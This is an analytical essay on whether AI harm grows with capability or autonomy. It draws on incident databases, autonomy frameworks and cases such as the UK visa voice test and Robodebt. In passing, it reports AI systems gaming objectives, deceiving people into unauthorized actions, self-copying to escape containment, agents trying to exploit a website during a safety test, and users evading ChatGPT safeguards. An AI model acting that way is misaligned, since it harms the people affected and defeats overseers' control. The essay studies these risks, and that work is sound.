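# Does harm from AI rise steadily with capability or autonomy?

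## What it means for harm to rise with capability or autonomy

Much of AI safety policy assumes that an AI system is more dangerous if it is more capable or acts with less supervision. Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards once their models reach set levels of ability, and some laws impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Greater ability can make more harm possible, since a program that can plan a cyberattack can do damage that a spelling checker cannot. But it also prevents accidents, as when a car that recognizes pedestrians more reliably hits fewer of them in the same traffic. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked at records of AI incidents and found only a weak link between capability and harm.

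Part of the disagreement is over what "dangerous" means. People who call a system dangerous may mean that it has hurt many people, that it hurts people often relative to how much it is used, or that it might one day cause a disaster.

### The terms

Harm is damage that has already occurred to people, property or institutions, such as the damage from a kitchen fire. Risk combines the probability of possible harms with their size, so a frayed cable behind the stove is a risk even in a house that has never burned. The European Union's AI Act also defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (OECD, 2024) uses "AI incident" for events that involve actual harm and "AI hazard" for those that involve only potential harm. A complete list of past incidents can therefore omit the largest risks.

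Capability is how well a system can perform tasks and how many kinds of task it can perform. A pocket calculator does arithmetic almost perfectly but nothing else, so a phone that does the same arithmetic and also translates menus is more capable. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving or watching each action. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs while its owner is at work has a lot of autonomy but very little capability.

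Authority is what a system's output can change in the world. A smoke alarm that only beeps may have the same detector as one wired to shut off the gas, but only the wired alarm can leave a family without heating. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI agents that look after computer services, draws a similar contrast. An agent with read-only access becomes more capable when it can choose its own diagnostic queries, but it still cannot alter anything. A much cruder controller may have the authority to run one pre-approved repair but no general ability to diagnose faults.

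Exposure is how often people use a system and how many people its actions reach. A loose stair in a train station will injure more people than an equally loose stair in a private house, because more people walk on it.

Monotonic means moving in one direction only. A child's height is monotonic because it never falls, unlike the outdoor temperature, which rises and falls over a day and a night. Harm is monotonic in capability if more capability never means less harm. A single real drop anywhere along the scale means harm is not monotonic, even if the most capable systems do far more harm than the least capable.

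### Four versions of the claim

"More capable systems are more harmful" can be a claim about any of four quantities. The first is total harm, the sum of all the damage done by systems at a given level of capability. The second is harm per use, which is that sum divided by the number of times people used the systems. The third is harm with all else equal, which compares a weaker and a stronger system in the same job, with the same users, checks and authority. The fourth is the chance of catastrophe, a loss so large and rare that it may never have occurred.

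Something can have a higher rate of harm and still cause less harm in total. In the United States, motorcycles kill far more people per mile than cars do, but cars kill more people in total because there are so many more of them.

Each version also needs its own kind of evidence. Incident reports help measure total harm. Measuring harm per use also requires the number of uses, which companies often don't publish. Comparing levels of capability or autonomy with all else equal requires an experiment or a natural experiment. There may be no record of catastrophes, so analysts have to model how one could happen.

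### A worked example

A simple formula shows how the versions separate:

H = N × p × (1 − c) × s

H is expected harm, the average total if the same period were repeated many times. N is the number of uses, p is the system's error rate, c is the chance that someone catches an error before it does damage, and s is the loss from each uncaught error. Capability mostly affects p, exposure affects N, and authority affects s. Autonomy tends to lower c because fewer people are watching.

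This structure is standard in risk analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes a method that combines how often a dangerous chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to its end, and how much harm results.

The numbers in this example are invented, and each error that users miss costs $1,000. A weak system gets 1,000 uses and makes an error in one use out of five, or 200 errors. Its users know it is poor and check its work, so they catch 90 percent of the errors and miss 20, for a loss of $20,000. A middling system is good enough that it attracts a million uses and people check it less. It makes 50,000 errors and users catch half, so the loss is $25 million. A strong system, also with a million uses, makes only 1,000 errors. Its users have nearly stopped checking and miss 800 of them, for a loss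 of $800,000.

| Invented figures | Weak | Middling | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses (N) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Chance of catching an error (c) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss per uncaught error (s) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total expected harm (H) | $20,000 | $25 million | $800,000 |
| Expected harm per use | $20 | $25 | $0.80 |
| Total if every system had a million uses and c = 0.5 | $100 million | $25 million | $500,000 |
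| Chance of a $100 billion loss | none | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Total expected harm with that chance included | $20,000 | $25 million | $100.8 million |

Total harm rises steeply from the weak system to the middling one, then falls by about 97 percent. With all else equal, harm falls at every step. Someone comparing only the weak and middling systems could therefore truthfully say that capability multiplied total harm more than a thousandfold, or that with all else equal it cut harm by three quarters. The middling system makes a quarter as many errors per use as the weak one but does slightly more damage per use, because its users let through five times the share of errors.

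Suppose that the strong system also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a single $100 billion loss. That adds $100 million to its expected harm, for a total of about $100.8 million, and expected harm again rises from the weak system to the strong one. But 999 times out of 1,000 the loss doesn't happen, and an observer counting damage sees $800,000 and concludes that the strong system is much safer than the middling one. The ranking by expected harm depends on the probability of the large loss, which ordinary incident counts can't reliably estimate. The strong system has the highest expected harm of the three if that probability is above about 1 in 4,100. At 1 in 10,000, its expected harm is $10.8 million, less than half that of the middling system.

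The formula is a teaching device, and it makes an important simplification by treating each factor as if it could change independently of the others. Jackson and colleagues object that most current risk models assume such independence and that the assumption is rarely justified. In the example, people use the weak system little and check it closely *because* it is weak. If it had a million inattentive users, the loss would be $100 million or more, but few people would deploy it that way unless someone made them.

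A larger omission is that the formula counts only errors, but a system can also do harm by working well. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, separate harm caused by an AI's inadequacy, such as a self-driving car that crashes because it fails to recognize an object, from harm caused by its capability, such as help with a novel bioweapon. More capability should reduce the first kind and increase the second. They acknowledge that the boundary can blur, since a model's falsehoods can be seen as either poor accuracy or skill at fiction. They also point to the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief stock market collapse caused partly by trading algorithms that were each working as intended. The formula would have put the harm at zero because no individual algorithm made an error.

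Harm from deliberate misuse depends on different factors. For cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues describe models in which AI assistance can increase the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches, the chance that each step succeeds, and the resulting damage. A more capable assistant can increase all of these at once. All else equal, harm from accidents should fall as capability rises and harm from misuse should grow, so the direction of overall harm depends on the mix of the two. This is roughly why Jackson and colleagues want people to treat capabilities as sources of risk instead of as risks. Whether a capability measured by a benchmark leads to injury also depends on the attackers' intentions and the targets' defenses, both of which vary from place to place.

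### The case that risk rises with autonomy

The best-known argument for a steady rise concerns autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase with each bit of control handed over to an AI agent. An agent here is a software system that makes its own plans in an environment it cannot fully predict. The researchers sort such systems into five levels according to how much of a program's course the AI model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between two paths. At the third, it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether to carry on with another step. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and this is the only level the researchers want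 developers to avoid.

They reached that position by collecting statements about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and the news, grouping them under 14 values such as privacy and efficiency, and reasoning about how greater autonomy would affect each one. They judge that more autonomy adds risk for nine of the values, including safety, security and privacy. For the other five, it can help or hurt. For example, an accurate agent improves efficiency, but efficiency suffers when somebody has to sort out a long series of the agent's mistakes.

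They give two reasons for the safety verdict. Steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into a harmful sequence, and an agent that operates a computer the way a person does can delete files or spend money on a stored credit card without setting off any alarm. In the formula, c falls because nobody reviews the individual steps, and s grows as the agent gains access to more systems.

This argument is careful, but it isn't based on a count of incidents at each level of autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues also don't weigh benefits against risks. Under safety, they mention robots that could defuse bombs in place of people, but then mark safety as a value for which autonomy only adds risk. Their historical example also fits a slightly different conclusion. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations,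 and people averted the danger by checking one warning system against another. This strongly supports human checks where a single mistake could be ruinous. However, the computers were primitive, and the false alarm didn't become a war because they had no authority to launch anything.

The same complication arises in a second position paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues. They cite Mitchell's group and use a three-level scale of autonomy. At the first level a system pursues objectives people set, at the second it adapts to changes in its surroundings, and at the third it develops its own objectives. They object to the third level without responsible human oversight. But they also write that lethal weapons at the second level, if nobody oversees them, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence. If that is right, control over weapons matters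 more than the step from the second level to the third.

Gipiškis and colleagues make a tighter argument that risks increase with autonomy. They write that systems at higher levels pose all the risks of systems at lower levels, plus new ones. People can misuse even a simple system. One that learns during operation can also find ways to score well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted. One that can change its inputs and outputs with help from people or other systems may deceive or persuade them into taking unauthorized actions. At the highest level, a system that can modify or copy itself might escape the closed environment in which its developers run it.

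Even if the list is right, expected harm need not rise, because a longer list of risks can have a smaller total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a simple system can fail in one way, with a 10 percent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. Its expected harm is $100,000 a year. A more autonomous system can fail in that way and in two new ways that would each also lose $1 million, but better engineering has cut the yearly chance of each of the three to 1 percent. Its expected harm is $30,000 a year. To show that more kinds of risk mean more harm, the argument needs a further premise, for instance that the old risks do not shrink as the new ones arrive, or that the new ones are large enough to outweigh any reduction in the old ones.

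For some outcomes that second premise is plausible. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss adds $1 million a year to expected harm, ten times the simple system's $100,000. The harm from escape and self-replication, the risks at the top of the scale, could also be very large. The superset argument is therefore decent for the chance of catastrophe but poor for everyday harm. It also does not follow from the scale itself. Gipiškis and colleagues define the second of their six levels by opacity, meaning that a supervisor cannot see how the system gets from input to output, and all the higher levels as transparent, so any risk that comes purely from opacity would disappear above the second level.

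A more hedged version of the claim has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that risks "generally increase" with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. Its exceptions include a robotic lawn mower, which is autonomous but has little generality or intelligence, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is highly capable but only in one narrow domain. A future self-driving car could outperform every human driver and still pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because driving is all it can do. This exception covers only loss of control, which means people being unable to steer or stop an AI system, so the car could still run someone over.

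Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also reject the idea that danger simply rises as AI becomes more capable. They argue that a catastrophe caused by an autonomous system would require a combination of properties, including access to outside systems, persistence over time and weak safeguards. They add that even fairly limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely or connect them to consequential decisions.

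### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that capability and autonomy need not rise together. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a decision the developer makes separately from capability.

Their five levels follow the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that capability can stay fixed while autonomy changes, they imagine one agent at all five levels, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for research on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries. With an approver, the agent does the research alone and stops only for things like a password or a sign-off. An observer can only read a log and press an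 emergency off-switch.

An agent can also have a lot of autonomy and little capability. One whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day with nobody watching. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea at the oil company ExxonMobil by scoring what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. The capability score sets only the maximum permission an agent can have. Much then depends on whether someone can undo the agent's actions. A programmer can roll back a coding agent's changes to stored source code, but no one can roll back commands to an industrial chemical process.

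Zheng and colleagues still expect failures to become harder to contain as permitted autonomy increases. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, uses the slogan "capability is not permission" and says the evidence required of a system should increase monotonically with its autonomy. This rule sets out duties, and it can be sensible whether or not harm also increases monotonically with autonomy. If regulators enforced it well, harm might even fall as autonomy rose, since only thoroughly tested systems would reach the upper levels.

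Measuring autonomy separately from capability is harder than defining it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. Feng and colleagues propose measuring the least user help an agent needs to reach a set score. But a more capable agent will need less help, so it would also score as more autonomous on their test. The test measures how much autonomy an agent could sustain, which may be well above what its developer allows.

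Some company safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money on its own as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can do this unaided with one that succeeds only once a user clicks "approve". A test of unaided success would rate the second agent as safer, but they think the two pose similar risks. A user who approves everything catches nothing, so c is close to zero in both cases. They also allow that human involvement can make results worse, for example when the material is too complex for the user to follow and the user's corrections introduce mistakes. Handing over control would then reduce harm. They present this as an exception, and expect the risks of fully autonomous agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases.

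## What the AI Incident Database shows about capability and harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Mia Hoffmann (2025), a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wrote that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". The evidence came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI hurt someone or came close. Those cases leave little doubt that weak systems can do serious damage, but they are much poorer evidence on whether stronger systems do more or less of it.

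### How a case gets into the database

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or other public document through a web form, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. Most people who submit a report do so only once, but a handful have submitted hundreds, and the most prolific are current or former editors. By mid-November 2026, the database's numbering had reached Incident 1828.

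*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions. Was there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the event? Did harm or a credible near miss result? Is the evidence adequate? The AI need not be the main cause, as long as the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The guide counts prediction and classification as AI, so a simple scoring algorithm can qualify as easily as a chatbot.

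An event is a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't qualify if nobody relied on it. These rules are sensible for a record of harm, but they leave out most cases where a capable system or an alert user prevented damage.

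Each entry in the AI Incident Database adds one to the count, whether it covers one victim or thousands. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one incident in which a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, and another in which automated moderation on the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

The AI Incident Database's editors record what public sources allege and don't investigate for themselves. CSET's researchers apply a stricter test, which requires that someone experienced harm directly linked to the AI system's behavior. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 incidents in law enforcement met that test, but only 6 of 15 in education did. An earlier set of annotations in the database had 41 incidents with harm, 15 near misses and 44 with unclear outcomes.

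### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann first studied more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. For each one, the researchers had traced the "chain of harm", the series of events between the AI's deployment and the damage. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in these chains and called them mechanisms. But those incidents were not a random sample, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023. Hoffmann then drew a random sample of 200 incidents and sorted them by mechanism to check that the six still fitted.

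| Mechanism | Does someone intend harm? | How the harm arises | Example from Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Online shops allegedly rigged search results to favor their own brands |
| Misuse | Yes | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes | Users of the forum 4chan faked celebrities' voices saying hateful things |
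| Attack | Yes | Someone tampers with a system or tricks it | Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards to obtain instructions for crimes |
| AI failure | No | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased output | An Arkansas algorithm wrongly calculated home-care hours for disabled people |
| Failure of human oversight | No | People supervising the system miss its errors or accept them | UK officials canceled visas after a faulty voice check |
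| Integration harm | No | A working system does damage in the setting where someone put it | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff erratic shifts at short notice |

AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders usually can't see which model is behind an app. The categories add up to more than 200 because an incident can have more than one mechanism.

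Hoffmann takes the 89 failures as a sign that organizations keep using AI for jobs it can't yet do reliably. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already made a similar argument, objecting that both promoters and critics of AI tend to assume it works. Debates about fairness, for example, often treat accuracy and fairness as a trade-off, which makes little sense if the system isn't accurate to begin with. In one of the paper's examples, New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100 percent. In another, Michigan's MIDAS algorithm wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people it flagged had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

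Raji and colleagues started from a different database of more than 800 cases and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four groups. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down under real conditions, or couldn't do what their sellers claimed. The cases are good evidence that AI can fail in many ways and that better engineering would have prevented some of the harm. They can't show what share of AI systems fail, because the researchers chose only cases of failure.

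It also describes an earlier generation of AI. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called worries about people losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature". In the database's Incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organization Epoch AI during another company's safety test in October 2026, and lack of ability doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

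### A voice test that flagged almost everyone

The UK visa case shows how a weak system can do large-scale harm even with people checking its output. Immigrants had to prove their English by passing the Test of English for International Communication, run by a testing organization called ETS. To catch people who took the test for others, ETS used voice recognition software that looked for the same voice on several recordings. When the software flagged a test, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid. ETS then gave the British government the list of invalid tests.

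Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings, so a flag was almost useless for identifying cheats. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 1,000 candidates had cheated and the software caught them all. It would have flagged 970 people, including 870 who were honest. The chance that a candidate had cheated would be 10 percent before the check and 10.3 percent after a flag.

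The human reviewers should have noticed, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and classed the rest as questionable, so they didn't fully clear anyone. In the invented example, they would have declared at least 486 results invalid, at least 386 of them from honest candidates. In the real case, the government canceled the visas of people on the list and began deporting them.

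Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Either could sway a reviewer who listens to one recording at a time. Apparently nobody looked at the results as a whole, although doing so would have revealed the problem.

In the formula H = N × p × (1 − c) × s, the error rate p was very high, the chance c of catching an error was low, and the loss s was large because the government acted on the results. A more capable voice matcher would almost certainly have done less damage in the same job, which counts against the claim that more capability always means more harm, all else equal. But that comparison is hypothetical, and we can't infer from one case how often weak systems do this kind of damage compared with strong ones.

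The Arkansas algorithm supports a similar conclusion. It set how many hours of home care disabled people received under a Medicaid program, and mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. The errors affected more than 19 percent of the program's beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found them until a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software.

More capability wouldn't help as much with integration harm. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the previous number, and officers arrived later at other emergencies. A more accurate detector might send officers on fewer pointless trips, but every real gunshot it detected would still take them away from other calls.

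### Is the correlation real?

Hoffmann inferred that harm "correlates only weakly" with capability from the many cases in which specialized, single-purpose systems had done harm. The study classified incidents by mechanism and didn't score systems for capability or calculate a correlation.

The report also states its conclusion in three different strengths. The summary describes a weak correlation between capability and harm. The final section calls capability, as measured by computing power, an "inadequate predictor" of the propensity to do harm. The discussion claims only that this propensity "is not always tied" to capability. The cases fully support only the last version, which is enough to show that a policy limited to the most powerful models would miss a lot of harm.

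Nobody could calculate the correlation from the incidents alone, because the database leaves out systems that never hurt anyone. Similarly, you couldn't tell whether tall drivers crash more often from a list of drivers who crashed unless you also knew the heights of drivers who didn't. Scoring the systems that are in the database would be difficult too. Hoffmann couldn't assign 48 incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample, to design or misuse, and information about the underlying system was missing for those incidents.

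Some of Hoffmann's own evidence also points to a stronger link between capability and misuse. General-purpose models appear in more of the database's misuse incidents than specialized systems do, and Hoffmann explains that they are easy to misuse because they do many tasks well. If capability reduces failures but increases misuse, pooling all the incidents could produce a weak correlation between capability and harm even though capability strongly affected both.

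### The missing denominator

Aviation has a good measure of people's exposure to danger, the passenger mile. Air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. AI has no equivalent measure, so incident counts can't be converted into a rate.

This matters because simple systems have been around longer and are used almost everywhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the database lists 90 incidents caused by simple systems and 10 caused by highly capable ones. If people used the simple systems 900 million times and the capable ones 10 million times, the capable systems caused ten times as many incidents per use. The database would list the same counts if people had used both equally often, but then the capable systems would have caused only one-ninth as many incidents per use.

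In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to supply a denominator for one kind of harm by estimating how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the United States had with chatbots. They also estimated how often the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage the user. Because no direct count existed, they started from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have such conversations and assumed that other chatbots were similar. They estimated that ChatGPT responded badly 60 percent of the time until July 2025 and 8 percent of the time by the end of that year.

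| US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |

The database entries suggest that the problem grew sixfold. The estimated number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the estimated rate per conversation fell by almost half. If a bad response counts as harm, this is a real example of total harm rising while harm per use falls.

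The estimates are rough. Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that allowed for errors in them and found a 59 percent chance that use had grown while harm per use fell, a 32 percent chance that the trend was too unclear to classify, and a 10 percent chance that harm per use had grown. ChatGPT may also be unrepresentative of companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers. The researchers credit the improvement to better safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how capability itself affects harm.

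News coverage is a poor denominator for an incident rate. The OECD, which runs its own monitor of AI incidents, points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. That share could fall simply because journalists are writing more about AI companies' finances.

### What journalists and editors miss

The database depends on the press, which favors some stories over others. Hoffmann expects it to overrepresent human misuse, especially of generative AI, compared with less spectacular integration harms. Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent cases from rich countries, famous companies and English-language news, and to underrepresent cases from inside private organizations or from routine administration.

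These biases probably hide more harm from older, simple software than from chatbots. If so, simple systems cause a larger share of total harm than the database suggests, and Hoffmann's conclusion is stronger than it looks. But the database doesn't record how much each system is used. Older software is used an enormous amount, so its harm per use could still be lower than the incident counts suggest.

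The editors' curiosity also affects the counts. Of the 148 incidents they added between May and July 2026, at least a dozen came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. That is more than the 11 in the whole category of agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backward through the local news. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

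Other harms never become incidents because they build up gradually across many people, with no single event to report. Hoffmann mentions AI's energy consumption, students who rely on it too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. These harms may well grow with capability, since an AI that writes better essays is more tempting to a student, but the database can't be used to test that.

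### Why a quiet record says little about catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is missing from the database because a risk has to materialize before it counts as an incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call this definition of an incident "eventy" in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. The editors file an unexploited vulnerability as an "issue".

Even a perfect record of past events would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose the chance of one were the same every year and six years had passed without any. If that chance were 39 percent a year, six years without a disaster would still happen about one time in 20. Those six years therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, an annual risk that almost everyone would consider intolerable. The chance is also unlikely to stay the same while the systems change so much, so years with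 weaker models are an even poorer guide to years with stronger ones.

Hoffmann's "to date" is therefore important, because the weak link between capability and harm concerns only harm that has already happened. It is compatible with a risk of catastrophe that rises steeply with capability, but it isn't evidence for such a rise.

### Autonomy and severity

CSET's annotators also recorded how autonomously each system was operating at the time of the incident. At Level 1, the system runs without anyone overseeing it. At Level 2, it acts on its own while a person watches and can override it, as with driver assistance. At Level 3, it makes suggestions and a person chooses whether to follow them. Level 1 is the most autonomous, so the scale runs in the opposite direction to the one Mitchell and colleagues use.

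The UK voice test belongs at Level 3 because ETS staff had to confirm each invalid result, but in practice their checks provided very little protection. Comparing incident counts across the three levels would therefore mix effective supervision with supervision that was mostly a formality. The comparison would also require the number of systems in use at each level.

The OECD's monitor, with about 19,660 entries by December 2026, has a broader scope. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it includes hazards as well as incidents, so the number of entries is not a count of harmful events. For example, the OECD classes a news article about the possible use of AI for espionage, deepfakes and cyberattacks as a hazard because the article reports no actual harm.

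Incident counts also don't measure how severe the harm was. CSET left severity and the spread of harm to future versions of its framework. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of the university's AI Incident Tracker, partly fills this gap by rating every incident in the database on 13 types of harm, such as physical, financial and psychological harm, at five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. A language model assigns the ratings, and MIT reports that they match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. But the ratings are based only on news reports, and rating incidents one by one misses gradual harms such as job losses.

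In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyzed these ratings for 1,498 incidents and ten types of harm. Most ratings were low. For direct financial harm, for example, 1,166 incidents were at level 1 and only 10 at level 5. If a few severe incidents account for most of the damage, counting incidents could give a very misleading picture of which systems are most harmful.

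The study's main results are easy to misread, however. A Lorenz zonoid shows geometrically how unevenly several quantities are spread at once, and the related Gini index measures that unevenness. Giudici and colleagues applied both to the number of incidents at each severity level. Environmental harm was the most concentrated type, with an index of 0.461, and malicious content was the least, with 0.359. Their formula gives 0.462 when every incident is at the same level. Environmental harm scores close to that because nearly all the incidents are at the bottom of its scale, where MIT also puts incidents with no reported harm of that type.

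On a separate measure of how far direct harm reaches toward the severe end, malicious content ranked first and environmental harm last. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher concentration index doesn't mean greater severity. They suggest that the most concentrated types of harm may deserve a closer look, but concentration seems to me a weak basis for setting priorities. The analysis doesn't include the systems' capability, so it can't show whether more capable systems cause the severe cases.

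### What a proper test would need

A proper test would start from a sample of AI systems in use, including those that had never hurt anyone. For each version of a system, researchers would need a capability score, a description of its autonomy and authority, the number of uses, and the harm that followed. Atherton and McGregor point out that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, which is why versions matter. Researchers would have to compare systems that do similar jobs. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis should subtract any harm the AI prevented by replacing something worse.

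A case-control study, a cheaper method that medical researchers use for rare outcomes, could work here. Researchers would compare a set of incidents with a random sample of ordinary uses from the same period and kinds of work. If general-purpose models were involved in 40 percent of the incidents but only 10 percent of the ordinary uses, they would be involved in six times as many incidents per use as the other systems. The researchers wouldn't need to know the total number of uses, but they would need a fair sample of them, which only the companies could provide.

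They would also need better information about the incidents themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that public reports leave out details that can reveal why an agent acted as it did, such as its written reasoning and browser history. The European Union and California require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither requires the authorities to make those reports public.

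## Robodebt, a simple averaging rule used on hundreds of thousands of people

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme to recover welfare overpayments, is unusually well documented. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents about it and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview. The scheme's central calculation was little more than dividing a year's earnings by the number of fortnights.

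### From 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each fortnight's benefit on their actual earnings in that fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services (DHS) had compared those reports with the annual earnings that employers gave to the tax office. Each year, compliance officers checked the 20,000 or so files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted each recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. DHS could raise a debt only after this investigation.

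Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. DHS now treated the employer's annual figure as enough to prove a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. A computer matched the two sets of records, and DHS wrote to the recipient to ask about any difference. If the recipient didn't reply, or the reply didn't account for the difference, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the period, calculated an overpayment and could add a 10 percent penalty. DHS could then take the money from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

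The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. Those who logged on could end up worse off by truthfully confirming their annual total, because nobody had warned them that the system would then average it.

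DHS officials conceived the scheme, and its savings depended on involving as few staff as possible. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed in February 2015 that officials should develop it, and Cabinet approved it soon afterward. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three tax years. By late 2016, DHS was sending 20,000 letters a week, about the number of reviews it had previously done in a year.

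The data matching was old, but Robodebt gave its output more authority and applied it to far more people, with fewer staff to catch mistakes. In the harm formula, N rose about fiftyfold while c fell, so harm could grow greatly with almost no change in capability. This fits the claim that harm rises with autonomy, but DHS changed the standard of proof at the same time, so the case can't isolate the effect of removing staff.

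### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a single adult without children earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights of the 2012–13 tax year and nothing in the other 13. Newstart Allowance, then the main unemployment payment, was about A$493 a fortnight. The first A$62 of fortnightly earnings didn't affect it. Each dollar from A$62 to A$250 reduced it by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 by 60 cents.

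This person claimed the allowance only while out of work, correctly reported earning nothing, and received the full A$493 each fortnight. The employer later told the tax office that the person had earned A$26,000 that year. The averaging rule divided this by 26 and assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight. On that income, the income test takes off A$94 for the first band and A$450 for the second, a total of A$544, which is more than the whole allowance.

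| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$493 |
| Correct benefit on actual earnings | A$0 | A$493 |
| Benefit due according to averaging | A$0 | A$0 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$493 |

Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is about A$6,400, and the penalty could add A$640, but the person owes none of it. For someone like this, averaging could only err in the government's favor, because they earned nothing while on benefits and the average couldn't be below zero.

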